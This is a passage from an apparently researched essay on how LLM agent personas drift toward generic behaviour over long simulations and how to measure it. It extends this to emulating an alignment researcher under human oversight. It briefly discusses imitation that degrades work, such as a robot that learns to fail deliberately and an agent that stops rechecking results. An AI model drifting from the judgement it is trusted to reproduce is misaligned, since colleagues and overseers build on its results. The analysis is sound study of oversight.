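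Xiao and colleagues make the broadest claim about change over time. They write that an agent's original description loses influence as a simulation goes on, and that long simulations "may converge behaviors toward uniformity". This claim is a single sentence in a list of limitations, and they report no measurements to support it. They ran the same simulated day more than once and found that the agents moved around the town in very similar ways, with a correlation of 0.94. That tests whether a run is repeatable, not whether the agents stay distinct for longer than a day.

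Their main experiment shows that experience can change agents. Using GPT-3.5, they simulated a lead leak into the town's water. They then started two new simulations in clean towns with the same residents. In one town the residents remembered the leak, and in the other they had only ordinary memories. Four agents in each town had to spread a rumour about water pollution. The rumour reached 23.4% of the residents who remembered the leak and 7.4% of those who did not. These figures include the four rumour-spreaders, who account for up to four percentage points of each.

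In the town that had had a leak before, one of the rumour-spreaders, a rebellious teenager called Michael, told a neighbour about a lead leak at the park, a detail that was not in his instructions. Some of the rumour-spreaders there also urged residents to protest at the town hall, which the researchers had not expected.

This result complicates both sides of the argument. The memories changed the residents, so they differed from their counterparts in the other town despite sharing the same starting descriptions. But all the residents of one town remembered the same disaster, which may have made them more like one another. An agent's history preserves its individuality only if it differs from the other agents' histories.

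*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera.AL, offers better evidence that differences can last. The researchers placed 50 agents with distinct personalities in the game Minecraft for more than four hours (twelve days of game time). The agents could choose whom to spend time with, and introverted agents consistently ended up with fewer connections. When the researchers removed the software modules that track social relationships, agents' feelings toward each other became more neutral, so agents with a richer record of each other had more varied relationships. The report names GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the one used in its tests of single agents.

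Still, the total number of connections over a whole run would look similar if the introverts had started out very shy and become sociable by the end. Twelve Minecraft days also contain only a few hours of conversation, so they are not comparable to twelve days of a person's life.

The other evidence for growing differences is informal. Kaiya and colleagues observed that their agents behaved consistently at first, but their actions began to differ with experience. Their example is Lizhi, a police officer who at first kept returning to the hotel or the doctor and later did a wider range of things. Lizhi became less predictable, but this doesn't establish that he became more different from the other agents.

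Simulations of larger societies have so far added little on this question. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes AgentSociety, which has more than 10,000 agents, and OASIS, a social media simulator that can handle up to a million. Herd effects and polarization appear in OASIS. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* also mentions a simulation with scripted roles in which agents that deviated from the group adjusted their behaviour after others criticised it, although nobody had designed them to conform. These results describe groups, and group-level measures can miss changes in individuals. If John and Tom swapped opinions about Sam Moore, the town would be as divided as before, even though both men would be out of character.

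Almost all measurements of influence on characters come from models released between 2022 and 2024. No one appears to have rerun Smallville with a 2026 model to check whether Isabella still takes up literature. Newer models may be better at refusing in character, but the results on anchors are a reason to test each model rather than assume that it is.

### How people influence one another

Real people also pick up interests from those around them and yield to group pressure. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people's opinions shifted more when they talked with several language-model agents than with one. A real café worker who spent two days planning a party with book lovers might well want to read more afterward.

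The question is therefore whether an agent changes as much as its source person would, in the same direction and in response to the same people. Hardly any of these studies include people for comparison. Taubenfeld and colleagues come closest, comparing their agents' debates with an experiment that Hobolt and colleagues (2023) ran with Labour and Conservative supporters in England. When people discussed government policy with supporters of their own party, they became more polarized, whereas the agents became more moderate. The comparison is rough because the countries and topics differ.

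People also differ in how easily others sway them, and this is part of their character. An agent based on a stubborn person should barely change its opinion in a debate that wins over an agent based on an impressionable one. If both shift equally far towards the model's default opinion, they have lost that difference, even if each new opinion sounds plausible.

A person can also agree out loud while disagreeing in private. A real Isabella might tell a customer that a Shakespearean reading was a lovely idea with no intention of holding one, and she would remember that she was only being polite. Smallville's memory stream has no regular place for such private disagreement. The networked agents in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* write a short private justification at each step, and the software includes earlier justifications in later prompts. A similar note could preserve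 the difference between what Isabella said and what she thought. But the same agreeable model would write the note, and it might well record agreement there too.

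## Measuring whether an agent is still the same person after simulated time

Interviews before and after the simulation could show that the agent Isabella Rodriguez had changed, but detecting drift in any agent also requires comparing its answers with something outside the simulation.

### What a ranking and a single score miss

Smallville's evaluators ranked answers by how believable they were. If Isabella had started out indifferent to books and ended up a keen reader, they might have found her believable both times. They also ranked the versions of each agent against one another, so the rankings could have stayed the same if every version had become equally bland.

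An accuracy score is better because it compares the agent with a real person, but it covers only one moment. Even repeated scores can hide how much the agent has changed, because common answers are so often right. In a reanalysis of the 1,052 people, Park, Zou and colleagues report in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) that always picking the sample's most common answer matched 59.3% of participants' answers to a large survey of American attitudes. Agents with a person's interview and other survey answers in the prompt matched 72.8%. An agent that forgot everything about its source person and fell back on common answers might therefore lose only 13.5 percentage points.

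### A test to repeat at intervals

A better test asks the agent questions that the source person has answered, but whose answers the agent has never seen. The agent answers them before the simulation begins and then at intervals, say every ten simulated days. Each time, the researcher counts how often the agent's answers match those given by the source person, by the generic simulation (the model with no information about the person), by the agent's companions (the other agents it spends most time with), and by the agent itself before the simulation. A falling match with the source person shows a loss of fidelity. The other comparisons help show how much the agent's answers have changed and whether they have moved toward those of the generic simulation or the companions.

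The questions should include many on which the source person, the generic simulation and the companions disagree. If all three favour longer library opening hours, the agent's answer to a question about those hours cannot show which of them it is following.

Interviewing an agent must not change it. If the interviews went into its memory stream, it could repeat its earlier answers. *ContextEcho*, the study of long coding sessions, avoids this by copying the session at a chosen point, questioning the copy and discarding it. *SPASM* (2026) asks a persona questions, such as what motivates it at this stage of its life, before and during a conversation. It measures drift as the distance between the embeddings of the two answers. That distance doesn't show the direction of a change, and it can grow when the agent rephrases the same idea. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems but don't capture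 a person's tone.

Some variation is chance. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two copies of an agent with identical memories may answer differently. Two runs from the same starting point will also contain different events. A researcher can measure the first kind of variation by questioning several copies at the same moment, and the second by repeating the whole simulation. If an agent changes by more than its copies differ from one another, it has really changed. If it changes in the same direction in most runs, the cause is probably the model or the architecture rather than a chance encounter.

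The variation between copies can be very small. Park and colleagues adjusted the correlation between agents' and participants' answers for the fact that neither answers perfectly consistently. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(person's reliability × agent's reliability)

On questions with ordered answers, the raw correlation between agents and participants was 0.64, and the corrected one was 0.74. The participants' answers correlated at 0.76 with their own answers two weeks later. From these figures, the agents' reliability works out to roughly 0.98, so they repeated themselves far more consistently than the people did. High consistency is therefore weak evidence of a good imitation, although it makes small changes easier to detect.

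### An invented example

Suppose an agent imitates a real woman called Ruth and spends thirty simulated days in a town. A researcher has 100 questions that Ruth has answered. The generic simulation gives the same answer as Ruth to 60 of them and differs on the other 40. Her answers to those 40 are her distinctive answers. The researcher asks several copies of the agent each question and records the most common answer, which removes most of the random variation.

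| Day | Same as previous interview | Same as day 0 | Same as Ruth (of 100) | Same as Ruth (of her 40 distinctive answers) | Same as generic simulation | Same as companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 74 | 22 | 66 | 61 |
| 10 | 93 | 93 | 71 | 17 | 73 | 62 |
| 20 | 93 | 86 | 68 | 12 | 80 | 61 |
| 30 | 93 | 79 | 65 | 7 | 87 | 62 |

Anyone who compared each interview with the one before would find the agent 93% consistent. Its answers would probably also fit together well, because more and more of them are what a typical person would say. It could score well on Abdulhai and colleagues' measure of line-to-line consistency, which penalises only contradictions between a character's own lines.

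But every ten days, the agent replaces five of Ruth's distinctive answers with generic ones. It also replaces two wrong answers with generic ones that happen to match Ruth's, so its overall fidelity falls by only three points each time. By day 30, it has kept 7 of its original 22 distinctive answers. Its agreement with its companions has hardly changed, so they probably did not cause the loss.

With only 100 questions, the fall from 74 to 65 correct answers could be due to chance. The agent went from right to wrong on 15 questions and from wrong to right on 6. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. On the distinctive questions, all 15 changes were from right to wrong, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The researcher has to choose the distinctive questions before the simulation starts, because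 otherwise they could select the ones on which the agent got worse.

### What repeated tests of personas have found

Most repeated tests so far cover a single conversation and an invented or fictional character. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one. The researchers gave each of two copies of a model its own instruction, such as always replying in French, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one copy, they went back to each round, replaced its partner's message with a test question, and scored the answer with a short program, for example by estimating how likely it was to be French. They found significant drift in LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5. Across 200 conversations, the LLaMA model gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's.

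They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text influences the next word. In a smaller LLaMA model, the share of attention on the instruction stayed roughly level within each reply but fell sharply from one turn to the next. Attention and instruction-following therefore fell together, though this doesn't show that one causes the other. A method that boosted attention to the instruction balanced stability and performance better than two alternatives, which makes a causal link more plausible. However, replying in French is much simpler to keep up than a character.

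Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, came closer to measuring character by using fourteen psychological questionnaires, which produce 40 scores. Pairs of agents discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship and regret, and filled in the questionnaires after the 12th, 24th and 36th. In tests of nine models without a persona, larger models drifted more. The smallest Llama 3.1 model showed no significant change on 23 of the 40 scores, compared with 7 for the largest.

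That doesn't necessarily make small models better at staying in character. They often answered that they were an AI, while larger ones invented personal details that stayed in the conversation and could affect later answers. Personas had mixed effects on two of the larger models. Llama's count of stable scores rose from 7 to 16 with outgoing, goal-oriented personas and to 10 with emotionally sensitive ones. GPT-4o's count fell from 5 to 2 with the outgoing personas and rose to 6 with the sensitive ones. The study also gave no questionnaire before the conversation, so it would have missed any change during the first twelve themes.

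*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing study to the test described above. Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, played eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds. The researchers tested the models' personalities once before any conversation and at nine later points, and compared the scores with reference scores for the character and with the same model's scores without a persona.

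On average, the personas moved away from their characters and towards how the model behaves without a persona, as Ruth's agent does in the example. This happened more in conversations where the user wanted help, for instance with a recipe, than in interviews about the character's life. The conversations fitted easily into the models' context windows, so the models had not lost the description. Every persona also received the same user messages, so the change cannot come from a partner that adapts to the agent, as it might in Li and colleagues' experiment.

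These studies mostly rely on an agent's answers to direct questions, which may not reveal how it behaves otherwise. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, personas with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Each persona talked for 18 turns with a neutral listener. After turns 6, 12 and 18, it rated its own symptoms on a 36-point scale, and three of the seven models rated the symptoms it had shown in the conversation.

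Between turns 6 and 18, personas with strong symptoms raised their own ratings by 0.2 points on average, while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5 (5.5 for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude). Five psychologists rated 20 texts from a related experiment and largely agreed with the model raters, so the observer ratings are probably meaningful. However, the raters agreed with one another less as the conversations went on.

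A persona may also show fewer symptoms because it has fewer occasions to show them. Someone who is easily distracted, for example, may seem attentive while chatting about a holiday. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) reports the same gap, and reports little drift in scripted conversations with tasks that call for the trait. In educational settings, the decline for personas with strong symptoms was 97% smaller. A repeated test should therefore also put the agent in situations where the trait would show, and use comparable situations each time.

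Drift can appear early. *ContextEcho* followed one coding session through 9,643 steps and often found the change already present at the first measurement. It used meaningless filler text of the same length as a comparison, so length alone doesn't explain the result. Seventeen of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower on a 3-point scale of how well they kept to their usual assistant manner. Shuffled text from the session, or text from an unrelated session, had a similar effect, so the models were probably reacting to the kind of text rather than to specific events in the session.

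*The Assistant Axis* (2026) seems to contradict this. It measured the internal activity of three open models and found that they generally stayed stable when discussing coding but drifted when discussing philosophy and therapy. However, its models, conversation lengths and measures differ from those behind the earlier finding. A model might also behave like an assistant while coding but still give an unusual answer when someone interrupts to ask about its favourite programming language.

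Fine-tuning can reduce how much agents change during a simulation. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated long civic meetings and checked how easily a classifier could attribute early and late turns to the right speaker. The average difference between early and late turns was 0.128 for prompt-only agents and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning helped in 12 of 18 comparisons. Later turns by the fine-tuned agents were often easier to attribute than early ones, perhaps because the agents had settled into their roles. But a caricature is also easy to recognise, so this measure alone cannot distinguish a better imitation from an exaggerated one.

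### Long conversations and stored memories

In all of these experiments, starting a new conversation could have removed the drift, because nothing from the old one would have carried over. In *ContextEcho*, a short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed it how to answer restored the usual manner of nearly all the models tested. Results with placebo messages suggest that much of this effect may come from the interruption itself, whatever its content.

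Drift through stored memories would survive a new conversation. If John Lin's memory stream contains the conclusion that he finds customers tiring, he can retrieve it tomorrow in a fresh prompt. A researcher can separate the two kinds by questioning four copies of an agent:

| | Original memory | Memory after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| **New conversation** | Starting point | Drift through stored memories |
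| **After a long conversation** | Drift within the conversation | Both together |

There is little evidence about the top-right cell. Ng and colleagues come closest, because their simulation saves each agent's self-written profile at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent has just changed it. Saving profiles only after a revision would have made change look more common than it was. Their results also depend heavily on the counting method. In one condition, the ruthless characters added nine more moral boundaries to their profiles than they removed, but the net gain fell to one after the researchers merged close paraphrases and excluded statements that were not about protecting others. The simulation puts each agent's original profile in every decision prompt, which may have kept the characters steadier than they would be in Smallville.

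With other memory designs, an agent could lose its character even if none of its reflections were mistaken. Kaiya and colleagues store an agent's background story in the same long-term memory as its new experiences, and their software removes older memories that closely resemble newer ones. If one of their student agents had a background memory that she loves playing the piano, and later stored a memory that she quite likes it, the software might delete the first. Their interviews about clubs and murder suspects did not test whether agents still matched their background stories, so it is unclear whether this happens.

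### Agents of real people, compared with the same people later

No experiment in the recent computer science literature appears to have run agents modeled on real people through simulated time and then compared them with the same people later. One may exist in another field, such as medicine or psychology. The nearest studies use panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly over several years.

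Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built agents to represent 500 members of a Dutch panel, using their background information and survey answers from before 2023. They compared the agents' answers with the same people's answers to different questions in 2023. Given no personal information, GPT 5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers. It matched 50.7% with the person's background, and 53.1% with a summary of their earlier answers plus the most relevant of those answers. The best result for any model was 53.6%.

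The agents did worst on subjective questions and for people with unusual answers, which is where individual character matters most. They also went through no simulated time between the old answers and the new ones. If an agent got a question wrong, the person might have changed since 2022, or the agent might have been wrong about them all along. Comparing against the person's earlier answer to the same question would help distinguish these two cases.

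*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* handles time more fully by following 100 members of a British panel through fifteen survey rounds. After each round, the software stores each person's reported life events as memories and uses them to train that person's own small add-on to the model. The agents receive real events in the order they happened, but they do not act or cause events.

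The study then compares how often agents and people switch from one answer to another between rounds. It measures the distance between the two patterns, where 0 means they are identical. With a small Llama model, the distance was 0.389 for agents with a fixed profile and 0.333 for agents with the full system. The full system did better, but the measure pools everyone in the sample. If Ruth became more religious and her neighbour less so, their agents could do the reverse and the distance could still be 0.

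The control results suggest that a method can move closer to a population's pattern of change without using the right person's history. With the Ministral model, agents that searched a memory of their own life events had a distance of 0.469, while agents with randomly chosen events did better, at 0.392. The full system did best, at 0.340.

Two other studies have data that could support a stricter comparison. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) has models predict how members of an American panel answered in 2019 from their answers in earlier rounds, going back to 1986, including past answers to the same question. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses agents of people who took part in sixteen rounds of a study between April 2020 and January 2021, and tests whether adding the date and pandemic news to the prompt improves predictions. In both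 studies, the model answers directly from a person's record. A researcher could use the same data to test simulated time by simulating the months between two rounds before the agents answer the later one.

### When the person changes too

Suppose Ruth's agent spends a simulated year in the town and then answers 35 of 100 questions differently than she originally did. The agent may have drifted from her, or Ruth may have changed her mind about the same things. The researcher can only find out by asking her again after a real year.

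The retest of the 1,052 people took place after only two weeks, so it reveals very little about how much someone changes in a year. Participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. As Park and colleagues note, the remaining differences can come from measurement error and uncertainty as well as from real change. Dividing an agent's accuracy by such a figure makes sense if no time passes for the agent. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), for instance, tests static agents of more than 2,000 people and reports an accuracy of 71.7%, which is 87.7% of the participants' own test-retest accuracy.

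Suppose Ruth repeats 80 of her 100 answers after two weeks but only 68 after a year, and her agent matches 65 of the answers she gives after a year. That is 81% of the two-week figure, so the agent seems to have lost a good deal of her character. But it is also 96% of the one-year figure, so the agent predicts her current answers almost as well as her own old answers do.

An agent that correctly predicted how the year would change Ruth could match more than 68 of her new answers, so the one-year figure isn't a ceiling. To find the ceiling, the researcher would have to question her again two weeks after the end of the year. If she still repeated 80 answers, an agent that simulated the year could match at most 12 more than one that assumed she had stayed the same.

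The number of changed answers is not enough to show whether an agent changed as the person did. Ruth changed 32 answers over the year. An agent that changed 32 answers at random would change only about 10 of the same ones, and might move some of those in the wrong direction. The researcher should count how many of Ruth's changes the agent shares and how many answers only the agent changed.

A second interview with Ruth would allow a more useful comparison. The researcher could compare her new answers with those of three agents: a frozen copy from the start of the year, the agent that lived through the simulated year, and a new agent built from the second interview. If the agent that lived through the year matches Ruth's answers less well than the frozen copy does, simulated time has made the imitation worse. If it matches them better, the agent has captured some of how she changed. The new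 agent shows how well the method can do with up-to-date information. The interview could also reveal what happened to Ruth, such as an illness or a new job, and the researcher could rerun the simulation with those events included.

Even then, one person is not enough, because Ruth has lived through only one version of the year, and a faithful agent that had different luck might end up with different opinions. This matters less with several hundred people, because their good and bad luck partly averages out. Existing panel surveys could show how much people usually change over a year on the questions they cover.

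A language model's own estimate of normal change would be a poor substitute. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared four models' estimates of how national values had changed with survey data. For countries that had moved in a clear direction, the models captured between 45% and 68% of the change. They also overestimated change in countries that had changed little. The study covered countries rather than individuals, but errors in both directions are a reason to doubt a model's estimate of how much Ruth should have changed.

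Researchers could test whether agents change for the right reasons by running the same experiment on people and on agents modeled on them. They could randomly assign half of the people to a month of weekly meetings with keen readers, leave the other half alone, and do the same with their agents. If the people who attended became slightly more interested in literature and their agents became devoted to it, the agents would be too easily influenced. The people without meetings would show how much interests change anyway. The experiment could show whether agents like Isabella generally change too much, but not whether any one agent had drifted, because nobody can observe how the same person would have turned out in the other group.

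## What this implies for imitating a researcher through a long project

Suppose Ruth, whose agent spent thirty simulated days in a town, works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. An emulation of her would read papers, run experiments and write notes for months, and her colleagues would rely on it to make the choices she would have made. Drift in those choices would matter more than drift in Isabella's taste in books, because other people would build on the results.

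### Why some alignment researchers want to imitate people

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat" in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. A copycat is an AI system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". If Ruth would never rig a safety test, her copycat wouldn't either, and nobody would have to foresee the problem and write a rule against it. The copycat might be able to do more than Ruth can alone, since it could imitate her working with help from other AI systems.

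Christiano still concludes that the approach is seriously flawed, because machines can rarely match people exactly. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If training rewards the robot for doing the same as the person, it gets nothing for stacking slowly, because the person never does that. Knocking the blocks over matches the person 5% of the time, so the robot gets the most reward by failing every time. Similarly, if a model can reproduce Ruth's false starts but not her good ideas, training it to match her more closely could make its research worse.

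In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose something close to an emulated researcher. They treat a language model as a predictor and a prompt as evidence about the world the text comes from. For instance, a user could describe a researcher starting a project and have the model predict the outcome a year later. They suggest predicting the most useful things humans might write, with alignment research as their main example. They warn against predicting the output of other AI systems, which may not be safe. In their view, trusting a model's step-by-step reasoning requires believing that the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner.

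A small change to a prompt can change which author the model predicts. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is an alignment research group), it wrote the opening of a report that claimed to present a solution.

They also explain what happens when a model has little information about a person. Told that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. But he grew up there, so a model with detailed information about him would infer another cause, such as an earthquake. With too little information about Ruth, a model would likewise explain her choices by what is true of most people.

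The same reasoning suggests that if two months of an agent's own notes sound like a language model, a good predictor should continue in that style even if the prompt names Ruth, because the notes are evidence that a language model is writing. This extends the argument to agents with long memories, and only an experiment could show how strong the effect is.

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the company Conjecture's goal of emulating human-like reasoning without copying a particular person, in systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". People might trust an upload, a detailed simulation of someone's brain, because they trust the copying process, even though they could not understand the result. Conjecture would rather build systems that people can trust because they understand them. An agent made from an interview and a language model offers neither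 kind of assurance, because an interview captures only a little of a person and the model's internal workings remain mostly opaque.

In the LessWrong comments on *Cognitive Emulation*, one reader asked how much people could simplify a brain emulation and still trust it with their lives. The reader argued that a heavily simplified version loses much of the benefit of having known and trusted a particular human. Other readers complained that Conjecture had not explained how to build such systems.

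The question about simplification applies to Ruth's agent too. Suppose her colleagues trust her because she has twice withdrawn her own papers after finding errors. If on day 40 the agent stops rechecking surprising results, her withdrawals are no longer a reason to trust its work, even if it still writes just like her.

### What surveys cannot show about research judgement

The agents of the 1,052 people answer questions about topics like politics, religion and family. Knowing Ruth's views on these subjects would help little in predicting whether she would believe a result that appeared in only one of five runs. The interviews also did not help Park and colleagues predict choices with money at stake. In five economic games, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own repeated choices. This is discouraging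 because research decisions also have consequences, although sharing money with a stranger is not much like choosing an experiment.

Training can improve an imitation when there are answers to learn from, as there are for surveys but not for an unsolved research problem. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, and it matched 75.2% of people's survey answers, compared with 69.0% without fine-tuning.

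It has no answers from Ruth either. The repeated test described earlier needs questions that the source person has answered, but by day 60 the agent faces choices that arose only in its own project. Ruth could say what she would do, but she might disagree with the agent just because she hasn't spent sixty days on the problem.

### How well models predict what researchers do

*ResearchTown* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) simulated a research community in which GPT-4o-mini played researchers, using profiles based on their papers. The model reconstructed the main points of each of 1,000 real papers from its authors' profiles, the papers it cites, or both. The table shows the embedding similarity between the reconstructions and the real papers.

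| What the model could use | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Neither authors nor cited papers | 46.08 |
| Authors | 55.24 |
| Cited papers | 65.30 |
| Authors and cited papers | 67.51 |

The cited papers helped much more than the author profiles did, and adding the profiles to the papers gained only 2.2 points. With a single author's profile, the score was just 49.0. However, the real authors chose which papers to cite, so the citations already reflect some of their judgement.

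Adding the authors' profiles raised the score most on the hardest third of the papers, from 56.02 to 60.89, and slightly lowered it on the easiest third. The large gain may partly reflect how Yu and colleagues defined the hardest papers, which were those where using the cited papers alone had scored lowest. Some of those low scores were probably bad luck, so another method would tend to look better on the same papers.

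Yu and colleagues also simulated peer review. Real reviewers' names are not public, so the study used agents based on the five researchers whose work was closest to each paper. The results therefore cannot show whether a model can imitate a particular reviewer.

Stronger models don't seem to gain much from knowing the authors either. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models predict a future paper's title and abstract from the earlier papers that influenced it most. GPT-5's predictions scored 5.64 for similarity to the real paper, on a scale from 1 to 10, while one of the influential papers, chosen at random, scored 4.31. Adding the authors' own earlier papers raised GPT-5's score to 5.72, a gain of 0.08 when each score has a margin of error of 0.06.

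Ajith and colleagues also combined several models to simulate a year of new papers. The simulated papers were less diverse and less novel than the ones people wrote in the same period. That resembles drift towards generic answers, but they compared two bodies of literature and did not follow any one researcher.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested predictions about whole research communities. They gave a model the earlier papers on a machine-learning topic, asked it for five ideas, and used another model to check whether papers from the following months matched them. GPT-4.1, working from a summary of recent papers, proposed at least one matching idea in 75.6% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in 94.9%, but its ideas were broader. Across most of the systems tested, the broadest ideas matched about 41% of the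 time and the most specific about 21%.

An emulated researcher could therefore score well by proposing vague ideas. If Ruth's agent suggested "making models more robust" every week, some later paper of hers would probably fit. Human judges might not solve this problem, because people often disagree about whether a paper carries out an idea. In an earlier study, eight annotators agreed only a little more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa of 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

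These tests suggest that knowing a paper's topic helps more in predicting its contents than knowing who wrote it. They provide less evidence about research judgement, because an abstract leaves out the experiments the authors abandoned and the results they refused to believe. Lab notebooks and signed reviews would make a better test, since they record what one person decided and why.

### How the person becomes a small part of the record

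The interviews with the 1,052 people produced transcripts with an average of 6,491 words. Suppose Ruth's agent starts with a transcript of this length and writes 2,000 words of notes a day. Her share of the record is

share = source words / (source words + notes per day × days)

After 60 days, the agent has written 120,000 words, so Ruth's 6,491-word interview makes up about 5% of the combined 126,491 words. The agent's notes are longer than the interview from the fourth day on. The table compares the interview with two larger archives, which might include Ruth's papers, emails and lab notebooks.

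| Day | Interview of 6,491 words | Archive of 100,000 words | Archive of 1,000,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 83% | 98% |
| 30 | 10% | 63% | 94% |
| 60 | 5% | 45% | 89% |

A small part of the record can still have a large influence. Twenty words about when Ruth gives up on an idea could matter more than a month of notes about file formats, as long as the software puts those twenty words in the prompt.

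Say the software stores everything in 100-word entries and retrieves 20 for each prompt. By day 60, the memory contains 65 entries from the interview and 1,200 notes. If the software picked entries at random, a prompt would contain one interview entry on average, and about a third of prompts would contain none. With the 100,000-word archive, the average would be nine.

Smallville retrieves memories by score rather than at random, which could make things better or worse. A search for how Ruth handles failure might return mostly interview entries. But when the agent has to decide whether to abandon an approach, the notes about that approach are more recent and share more vocabulary with the query. Ruth may have said in the interview that she once wasted a year on a project out of stubbornness. The agent needs that memory, but it could easily rank below twenty notes about yesterday's error messages.

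A larger archive helps less with reflection. In Smallville, the questions that start each round of reflection come from the 100 latest entries, and at this rate the agent writes 100 notes in five days. After that, its notes alone determine what it reflects on, even if the archive contains a million words. The archive can still supply evidence, because the search for answers covers the whole memory.

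A simple model shows how much that evidence could matter. Let D be how much of Ruth's distinctive character appears in the agent's conclusions, starting at 1. In each round, a share e of the evidence comes from Ruth's own words and the rest from the previous round's conclusions. Suppose each rewriting preserves 90% of what is distinctive in those conclusions. Then

new D = e + 0.9 × (1 − e) × old D

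Without any source material, D falls to 0.12 after 20 rounds. If 5% of the evidence comes from Ruth, D settles at about 0.34, and if half does, at about 0.91. The 90% is invented, and a real model may not weight evidence in proportion to its length. But whatever the exact figure, the loss eventually stops as long as every round includes some source material.

The kind of text in the archive also matters. Published papers are the easiest to collect, but they leave out most of the doubts and failed attempts, and often have several authors. Old emails may contain opinions that Ruth gave up years ago. A thousand words of her comments on a student's draft might reveal more about her judgement than ten of her papers.

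### Design choices that might keep the imitation faithful

The easiest protection is to keep Ruth's own material in a separate record that the agent can read but not change. If every prompt contains the whole interview and 5,000 words of project notes, the interview makes up 56% of that text on day 60, just as on day 1. Park and colleagues have tested prompts that contain the whole transcript, but only for single answers. Over longer conversations, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters faded even though their descriptions were still in the prompt. A separate record would therefore probably prevent the loss of source material, but it may not ensure that the model keeps using it. Including the whole interview also makes each prompt more expensive, and the agent would still need to search a large archive.

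The software could also label each memory with its author, so that Ruth's words, a collaborator's suggestions and the agent's conclusions remain distinct. Labels would take up almost no storage, and they would let a developer restrict a search to Ruth's own words or remove a conclusion the agent drew in error. They might also keep the agent in character, but this is an inference. A model might ignore them, or a label such as "written by the agent" might encourage it to write like an AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training models on text marked with its date and web address, so that a prompt can specify a reliable source, though they warn that such marks can be wrong or faked. A model trained this way might pay more attention to authorship labels.

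Another option is to require reflections about Ruth to cite her own words. "Ruth distrusts results from a single run" would need a passage from the interview, while "the second dataset contains duplicates" would need only project notes. In the simple model above, this rule raises e. The best experimental support comes from Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments, in which GPT-5.4 did better when it wrote new lessons without seeing its earlier ones. This supports basing conclusions on original material, but it does not test the rule for imitating people. As in Smallville, somebody would have to check the citations. The rule would also block true conclusions about anything Ruth never discussed.

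Scheduled retests have better support, because researchers have already used repeated questioning to detect drift in personas. For Ruth, the questions could come from past decisions that the agent has never seen, such as which of two odd results she investigated. Offering fixed options would avoid rewarding vague ideas. We do not yet know whether performance on such questions predicts judgement on a new problem. The decisions set aside for testing also cannot help the agent imitate her. With only 40 test questions, a fall from 30 correct answers to 26 could easily be chance.

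A developer could also restart the agent every week from the original record, keeping the data, code and results but discarding its notes about itself. Related methods have worked in other settings. A short reminder brought most models in *ContextEcho* back to their usual manner, and agents in the experiments by Wang and colleagues did better when they discarded their guidance after each task. Neither experiment restarted an imitation of a person mid-project. A restart would leave some drift in place, because the agent's earlier choices determine which data exist. If the agent stopped checking surprising results in week three, its restarted version would inherit those results, perhaps with no sign that they need checking.

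The last option is to ask Ruth. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, Christiano proposes a system that usually acts without supervision. Sometimes, at random or when another AI system suspects an error, it pauses before acting and a human overseer makes the decision. The overseer has time to understand the situation but does not see the action the system had chosen. An evaluator then tries to tell the two actions apart, and the system learns to make that difficult.

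Hiding the agent's choice from Ruth would matter because she might otherwise approve a sensible suggestion she would never have made herself. Christiano also makes a greater demand, that the overseer act in a way the system can imitate. He points out that if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, they share no way of moving. Ruth might have to avoid her best methods because the agent couldn't copy them.

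His proposal is theoretical, but it is easy to estimate how often it would catch drift and some of the work it would take. If Ruth reviews one random decision a day and drift has affected 20% of decisions, she has a 79% chance of seeing at least one affected decision in a week. If drift has affected only 5%, the chance is 30%. She also has to understand the project, and reading the notes from the first 60 days would take eight hours at 250 words a minute. By the end, the agent might have influenced her views. Reviewing suspicious decisions would catch more errors for the same effort, but random reviews give a fairer estimate of how common errors are.

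### Whether fidelity is the right goal

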